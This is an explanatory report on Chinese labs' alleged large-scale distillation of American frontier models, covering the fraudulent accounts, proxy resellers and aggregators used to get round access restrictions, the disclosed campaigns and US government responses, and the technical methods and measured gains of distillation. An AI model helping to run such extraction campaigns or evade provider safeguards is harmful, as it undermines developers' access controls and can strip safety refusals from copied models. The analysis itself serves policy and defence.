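# Keeping frontier AI capabilities out of rival states' labs: rules on model access, duties on providers and information sharing

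## What is being protected, and how can a rival lab get at it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. The best known come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their models over the internet but keep the models themselves on machines they control. Early in 2026, all three accused Chinese companies of abusing this access by querying American models in bulk and training competing models on the answers. The US government made the same accusation in April. It already restricted which advanced chips Chinese developers could buy. Now it also had to consider who may use American models and how much the companies selling access should have to find out about their customers.

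A rival-state lab is an AI developer with headquarters or owners in a state that the United States treats as an adversary. In practice this mostly means China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, lists China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia as "countries of concern" and would let the Secretary of State add others from a list of countries under a US arms embargo.

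### Weights and access

A trained model is physically a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are good, and the final numbers determine how the model responds to what a user types. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Anyone who has the file can run, modify and build on the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it.

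Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen family, both Chinese, are prominent examples of open-weight models. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can only send requests, called prompts, and read the responses.

Customers can reach a model in several ways. A software company will usually use the developer's API, an interface that lets the company's own programs send prompts and receive answers automatically, thousands of times an hour if needed. It can often reach the same model through a cloud platform, or through a reseller or aggregator that offers many companies' models behind one account. Individuals mostly use a subscription app such as ChatGPT. All the companies that legitimately offer access, from the developer to the reseller, are providers. Each extra company between the customer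 and the developer tends to leave the developer knowing less about who is using the model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes a September advisory in which three US agencies listed cloud providers and third-party aggregators among the channels that Chinese companies had used to obscure where their requests came from.

Middlemen resell access to models in places where the developer refuses to sell it. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic offers no commercial access to its model Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Proxy services get round this by running large numbers of accounts elsewhere and reselling access to them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, calls these services "transfer stations", as the Chinese market does,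 and notes that the existence of one does not prove that every customer behind it is training a model. Some customers presumably just want to use Claude.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Suppose a developer wants a small model to repair software better. It sends a stronger model a function that should return the average of a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty, and asks it to find and fix the fault. The stronger model explains in one sentence that the code divides by the length of the list, which is zero, and returns a few lines of corrected code. The developer saves the prompt and the answer as a pair.

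Next it gives the weaker model the same prompt and has it predict the saved answer one word fragment at a time. Wherever the weaker model gave a low probability to the fragment that the stronger model wrote, the training software adjusts the weaker model's weights slightly to raise that probability. Each pair changes very little, but after many thousands of pairs covering many kinds of fault, the weaker model can begin to repair unfamiliar code much as the stronger model would. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights for any of this.

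Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for models that recognised images and speech. Their student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Customers of commercial chatbots usually get only text, so distillation today, as Toner explains, mostly means having one model write training data for another.

Getting at a frontier model's capabilities can take only a few thousand of its answers, as one published case shows. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to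 train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team pays for a hard answer once and can train on it as often as it likes.

AI companies regularly distil their own models, because a small model costs less to run and responds faster. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models for this reason. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI also offer distillation to customers as an official service. Academics use it routinely in research. Even the agencies behind the September advisory called it "a legitimate and useful technique" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*).

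Distillation is an ordinary practice, but it worries Washington when it is done without the model owner's permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying gets round access controls, relies on fraudulent credentials or breaks terms that specifically forbid it. Training that keeps to the owner's terms falls outside the definition, so the same prompts can count as research or an attack depending on the contract the owner wrote. Distillation itself is not illegal. The term "extraction campaign" is best kept for large-scale distillation of a closed model against its owner's terms.

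### Four ways for capability to leave

Theft of the weights would give a rival lab the most, because it would have the whole model. Toner calls weights the type of intellectual property that frontier companies most need to protect, but the thefts she lists all involved other things. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. That spring, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. The remedies for theft are computer security and staff vetting, and rules about who may be a customer do little to help.

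Collecting outputs through an API yields less but requires no break-in. The outputs can be used for more than the simple prompt-and-answer pairs described above. Anthropic reported that labs generated tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and used Claude to do the scoring. The lab still needs its own base model, chips to train it on and skilled engineers. According to Toner, distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, but it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of the work. The scale can still be very large. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs.

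A lab can also gain from a frontier model without training on its outputs. Its engineers can have the model write and debug training code, run evaluations or analyse experiments, as engineers at American labs do. Anthropic, for example, says "We build Claude with Claude". Wildeford and Bearman argue that better coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks largely on their own) speed up AI development itself. They are writing about agents whose abilities a rival has distilled, but the argument applies equally to agents that a rival rents. This use is probably the hardest to spot, because the requests look like those of any software firm. A ban on training with the outputs does not cover it, but a rule about who may hold an account does, at least on paper. It is also sometimes unclear whether a lab is training on a model's outputs or using the model as a tool, for instance when it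 has Claude clean and grade a dataset that it collected elsewhere.

Finally, a lab can rent American chips in a data centre outside China and train its own model without using American ones. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule aimed at such arrangements (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also removed a January 2025 export classification for model weights.

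Chips and the outputs of frontier models partly substitute for each other, and a lab may lose access to both at once. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could delay the launch into 2027. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but they are consistent with Anthropic's argument that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips.

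Rules on model access mainly affect the collection of a model's outputs and its everyday use as a tool, and the rest of this report deals mostly with those two. It also covers rented chips where the same export law governs them.

### Who acts for the United States

No single agency owns the problem. The main bodies are these:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to which nobody may send items covered by those rules without a licence.
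- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, issued the memo that made distillation a government concern, NSTM-4 of 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out its commitments: to share information with AI companies, to develop defences with them and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed it and several other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect AI technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks".
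- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, handles civilian cyber defence and warns companies of threats.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates economic espionage and computer crime. It joined the NSA and CISA in the advisory of 8 September 2026, which named six Chinese companies.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in the Commerce Department, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI developers on a voluntary basis.
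- Congress writes the statutes on which the agencies rely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the model-theft bill on 22 April 2026; it would require the executive branch to identify and list the perpetrators, and would authorise sanctions on them.

"Frontier" can have a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their ability in cyber operations, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains.

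### The reasons for restricting access

The White House holds that the United States must prevail in AI to set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). On that view, anything that speeds up a Chinese lab harms American interests. Some documents support the military concern. Wildeford and Bearman cite procurement records in which the Chinese military asks for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and a study that found Russian developers adapting Chinese open-weight models for battlefield use in Ukraine. The records show that armed forces want these models, but not how much the models depend on outputs from American ones.

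Another reason is the possible loss of safeguards. American developers train their models to refuse to help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic argues that a model distilled from theirs is unlikely to inherit the refusals. This is plausible, though Anthropic's post offered no tests of distilled models to support it. If the lab then publishes the distilled model's weights, nobody can recall them. Kratsios warned, in remarks reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that distillation can also strip out protections meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

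Training on answers from American models also weakens chip controls, which are supposed to make a Chinese frontier model slow and expensive to build. Each phase of training that a lab shortens this way reduces their effect. Anthropic complains that observers then take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when part of that progress came from American models.

The commercial case is simpler. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024, according to an estimate Wildeford and Bearman draw from the research group Epoch AI, and they must earn it back from customers. A competitor that saves on development can charge less or give its model away. The companies making this argument stand to gain from restrictions on their rivals, and several face lawsuits from authors and artists over the material they used to train their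 own models. At a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

The strength of all these reasons depends on how much distillation contributes to the Chinese companies' progress, and the Americans disagree about that. The agencies behind the September advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Toner told the Senate that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor in their progress, and that measures aimed at distillation alone could easily do more harm than good.

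## What have the known extraction campaigns looked like?

The first public suspicions concerned DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to compete with OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data out through OpenAI's API. The public never saw the logs behind either claim, and Microsoft was not a neutral source because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

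R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called the chain of thought, is especially good training material because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer. American developers usually hide it from customers or show only a summary, and several of the later campaigns tried to extract the full version.

### The February 2026 disclosures

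A year after R1, OpenAI and Google both reported attempts to distill their models. In a letter to the House Select Committee on China, quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models*, OpenAI said it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Google's threat researchers described similar attempts against Gemini and said they had become more common over the previous year. Just Security, which summarises both disclosures, does not link any of the attempts on Gemini to a named lab.

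Anthropic gave far more detail, attributing over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, which had attracted most of the attention until then, accounted for a little over 150,000, less than one percent. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A programmer using Claude through an automated coding tool might make that many in days, so most of the accounts probably looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by patterns the accounts shared, such as near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times and all targeted the same narrow skill.

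The labs wanted somewhat different things. MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools. Moonshot also collected material on image analysis and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks those replies were meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects.

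Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, metadata (the technical details attached to each request) and reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of what the labs did with the answers, since Anthropic can't see inside another company's training runs. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing how a lab used them, because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model in question and could compare the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

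Anthropic did not publish the addresses, the metadata or the names of the researchers and partners. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting its detection methods, but outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

### The market in resold access

Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so the three labs went through proxy services. In April 2026, congressional investigators reported that Chinese users had kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad even after American developers tightened their controls. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* attributes the report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

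Much of the trade uses free relay software, which passes a customer's requests to an American model. Programmers on GitHub had copied and modified two of these programs about 11,000 times. According to the committee, operators who build on this software serve large customers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University. Vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, also openly sell accounts and subscriptions for American models, and Claude seems to be the most popular. The top listings showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, at a fraction of Anthropic's price.

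Anyone can look up code and shop listings, so this evidence is easier to check than much of the rest. It is much stronger evidence of demand for Claude than of distillation, since a university on a reseller's customer list could be using its access for almost anything. The committee called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". "Systematic" seems fair, but "strategically directed" would require evidence that somebody in government directs the trade, which a busy market in cheap accounts doesn't provide.

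Operators keep prices down partly through fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that they open accounts under false identities and pay with stolen cards, or use access credentials stolen from legitimate customers. One of the largest networks managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some operators also save their customers' conversations with Claude, usually without telling them, and sell the transcripts to AI labs. Being paid twice for the same request may help explain how these resellers can undercut Anthropic's prices.

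SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic. A lab that buys Claude's answers doesn't need to query Claude itself, so counting fraudulent accounts would not reveal it. MiniMax set up a proxy service behind a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic, which did not name the shell company, infers from this that the service exists to collect training data.

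Aggregators are a harder case because many are legitimate, and developers in the United States and Europe use them every day. But they can remove the information about who sent a request, which helps a lab stay hidden. Shared channels also make it harder to tell which lab sent which requests. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the totals for each lab depend on how well Anthropic sorted the traffic.

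### Alibaba and Kimi K3

The White House's memo of 23 April, issued a week after the House report, named no companies. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack against it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), which drew on CNBC reporting.

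In September, Anthropic said Alibaba's total for May to July was over 151 million exchanges. That period overlaps with the one covered by Anthropic's June letter to the Senate, which counted 28.8 million. Even if the later total includes all of those, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is more than two million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either Alibaba's operators sped up greatly after the letter, or Anthropic later traced to them a lot of traffic it had missed. Anthropic did not explain the difference.

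The next accusation came from the government. In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between different ways of reaching American models, and that it had used advanced Nvidia servers that were either newly acquired or in Thailand. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

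Kratsios did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, answered on X. He said Fable became available on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Other AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

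The two weeks allowed by Xian's dates were too short for anyone to collect Fable's answers and build a model of that size from them. But developers often finish training by refining a model on a fairly small set of selected examples, and two weeks might be enough to add some of Fable's answers at that stage. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 for this kind of training, and Anthropic observed MiniMax redirecting a campaign to a new model within a day. AI researchers disagreed over whether two weeks was long enough for this, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

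Moonshot wrote on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models the company had tested. Unless it used scores published by others, Moonshot had probably tested Fable itself by then, which would mean it had some way to access the model. Testing a competitor's model is routine and doesn't amount to distilling it.

### September 2026

The fullest government account is the 8 September advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They listed the models each company had used and repeated the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5 data. They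 also judged that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than the House committee's earlier allegation of strategic direction.

In the entries on the individual companies, the agencies did not explain how they knew any of this. Intelligence agencies rarely do, and some of the information may come from sources they need to protect. But the lists of models are specific enough to check against public release dates, and they don't match those dates very well.

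According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, existed by then. Claude 3.7 followed in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies were probably counting later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and was still releasing models under the V3 name at the end of that year. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give.

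Other claims have similar problems. The agencies said that MiniMax drew on Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. Here too, the agencies may have meant a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download and build on for free, so a lab doesn't need a fraudulent account to learn from it.

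These slips suggest that somebody merged lists of model names from several records without checking them closely against the products, though they don't show that the accusations are false. It is also much easier to obtain a record that a company queried a model than proof that the answers were used in a particular product. The advisory is probably more reliable on which companies used American models than on which models helped to train which others.

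Anthropic published its own findings two days later, on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The company described campaigns since February by seven Chinese labs, five of which also appear in the advisory. According to Stan's summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies' entry on Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, concerns billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

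| Lab | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | NSA, CISA and FBI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Over 23 million, May to July | Since at least mid-2025, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Since at least late 2024, for R1 and V3 |
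| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | By mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; its own proxy service | Late 2025, for M2 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not named |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts | Not named |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Late 2025 to early 2026, for Step 4 |

The agencies said StepFun had used four Claude models. Anthropic did not name the company in either of its disclosures, so the agencies presumably had sources beyond what Anthropic has published.

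Anthropic claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using outside coding tools. Xiaomi ran saved customer conversations through Claude to produce training data but, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not show customers the answers.

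The relayed requests contained things that customers would not have wanted an American company to see. One user, who Anthropic thinks is likely connected to the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi when they asked for an analysis of camera footage of one person's movements around Chengdu. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

If Anthropic is right, people who judged Kimi by its online service were sometimes judging Claude. The Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) notes that outsiders can test published weights themselves, but only the operator's records can show which model answered in an online chat.

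Some of the September evidence also goes beyond metadata, because the labs had Claude do parts of the training work and Anthropic could read what that work was for. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had it clean up reasoning transcripts, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June. Alibaba used it for research on model design. Anthropic said less about how it knew that Claude's reasoning had gone into three particular generations of Qwen.

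Anthropic's and the government's accounts of Fable do not quite match. Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had found since February targeted its Opus models, one tier below Fable, and it described only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. Zhipu's staff wanted Fable's cyber security skills, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable, although it covers the month K3 came out.

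This isn't a denial, because Anthropic presented its cases as a selection and said only that the "vast majority" of Moonshot's relayed requests went to Opus. Moonshot could also have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller, or the government could have learned of them from inside Moonshot. But Anthropic had good reason to publicise the copying of its best model, and had seven weeks to look for it after Kratsios' post. Until Anthropic or the government publishes more evidence, the claim that Fable helped to train K3 rests on the government's word.

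There is little independent evidence for the campaigns in general. The Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents shows that researchers in China do train models on the outputs of American models, but it covers only work they described openly. Nearly everything else comes from American companies that compete with the accused labs, or from a government that wants to slow those labs down. These accounts partly support one another, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic says that other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms. Several companies are unlikely to have invented such detailed and similar stories. Chinese labs have therefore very likely distilled American models on a large scale, but the exact totals and the links to particular products are much less certain.

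### Replies from the labs and Beijing

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September claims, and 林 reported that DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment sent outside office hours. Xian's post about K3 remains the most direct rebuttal from anyone at the labs, and he addressed only the dates.

The Chinese government has answered more forcefully. In July it rejected the accusation about K3 and insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened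 countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

The commerce ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use to learn from one another's models. In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it accused the United States of double standards, since some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the ministry was referring to open models that their Chinese owners offer to companies around the world, while the American complaint is about closed models and fake accounts. The ministry's statement did not address the fake accounts.

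## How much does a lab gain from another model's answers?

The number of exchanges in a campaign is a poor guide to how much the lab gained, because the same answers can help a great deal at one stage of training and hardly at all at another. Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from much of the public internet. In post-training, developers refine it, usually by fine-tuning it on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four things a lab can get from a stronger model: new training data, written reasoning, help cleaning data the lab already has, and grades for its own model's work.

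### Copying the teacher's text

The simplest method is to fine-tune on saved answers, as in the software-repair example. Call the prompt x and the tokens of the teacher's answer y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position t the student gives the teacher's actual token some probability q, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student model gave it a 50% chance, and 4.6 if the student gave it a 1% chance. Training on another model's answers therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different. *SODA* (2026) describes such training as the dominant way to distil a closed model.

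Classic distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every token v in the vocabulary, whether or not the teacher wrote it. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the teacher's probability:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Suppose that after "the code divides by the" the teacher gives "length" a probability of 60%, "number" 30% and "size" 10%. The classic loss uses all three probabilities, but a customer whose API returns only text sees just one word, perhaps "length". *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore calls the classic methods infeasible with closed models. The customer can still train the student on the teacher's text. Averaged over enough answers, the loss from this training differs from the classic loss only by an amount that the student cannot affect, so hiding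 the probabilities makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it.

Fine-tuning on written reasoning uses the same cross-entropy loss, but the text includes the working as well as the answer, which can make a large difference. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the untuned model scored 0.8%. Training on questions and final answers raised that to 3.4%, and training on the worked solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on which model wrote them.

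The same training helped much less on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition questions, the student scored 11% after training on final answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions. The arithmetic result probably overstates the method's benefit too. The untuned model's score of below 1% suggests that it often failed to answer in the format the test expected, and learning a format is easier than learning mathematics. The researchers also found that summaries of the reasoning helped, though less than the full version, so developers that show customers only a summary withhold only part of the value.

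With more data and a larger student, copying can reproduce much of the original model's performance. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the dataset at around 4 billion tokens and compares the students' scores with R1's. The largest Qwen student, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, although a footnote in Epoch's essay suggests that the students learned from R1's full probabilities. An API customer could fine-tune a student on text in the same way, using any model that reveals its reasoning.

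DeepSeek's smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation transfers capabilities "with minimal performance loss", which is roughly right for DeepSeek's largest student but badly wrong for this one.

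Long tasks cause a different problem, because a student that copies its teacher's work sees only the situations the teacher got into. A mistake can put the student in a situation its examples don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which concerns models that operate websites, cites a 2011 result that such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A task ten times as long could therefore produce up to a hundred times as many errors. If an expert instead corrects the student in situations the student itself reaches, errors grow only in proportion to length. Most of the campaigns targeted coding agents, which can work through hundreds of steps, so saved transcripts may have been less useful to the labs than their volume suggests.

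### Practice with a stronger model as grader

In reinforcement learning, the student model attempts each problem several times, the attempts are scored, and the training software makes the better ones more likely. Because the student trains on its own attempts, it learns to recover from its own mistakes. A short program can score a mathematics problem that has a known answer. But judging the conversion of a whole codebase to another programming language takes a capable model, as CNAS points out, and a lab can rent one to do the scoring.

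A stronger model can help here without revealing any probabilities. Hong, Wang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Tencent tested this in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The student, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, attempted each problem eight times. The teacher compared these attempts with four answers of its own and wrote a checklist of up to twelve weighted criteria. It then marked each attempt against the checklist, and the attempt's reward was the share of the total weight it earned.

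One problem was to find a whole number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd. An attempt with sound reasoning that missed the general proof earned 17 of 22 points. A fluent attempt with an invented derivation and a guess of 337 earned 5. When the researchers had a model give each attempt a single overall score instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

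Every method in the main comparison used the same student model, the same open-weight teacher model and the same roughly 17,000 training problems. The scores are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training method | What the teacher supplied | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% |
| Practice, scored with the teacher's probabilities | Probabilities | 32.8% |
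| Practice, marked against the teacher's checklist | Text | 45.9% |
| *The teacher itself* | | *56.5%* |

Practising on scored attempts helped far more than copying the teacher's answers, and scoring attempts with a text checklist worked better than scoring them with the teacher's probabilities. The researchers attributed the second result to the quality of the scores. When comparing a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one, the checklist ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, apparently because they were higher for fluent text in the teacher's own style.

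The table probably understates how much copying can help, since DeepSeek's student models improved a great deal when trained on nearly fifty times as many examples. It also doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the benefit of practice. The mathematics problems have known answers, so a lab could have scored the attempts with a simple program instead of a teacher, but the main comparisons don't include such a run.

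Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, through OpenAI's API. The student's average rose to 49.3%, only about three points higher than with the open-weight teacher. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 added less than two points. For a student this small, at least, using a closed American model instead of a free Chinese one made little difference.

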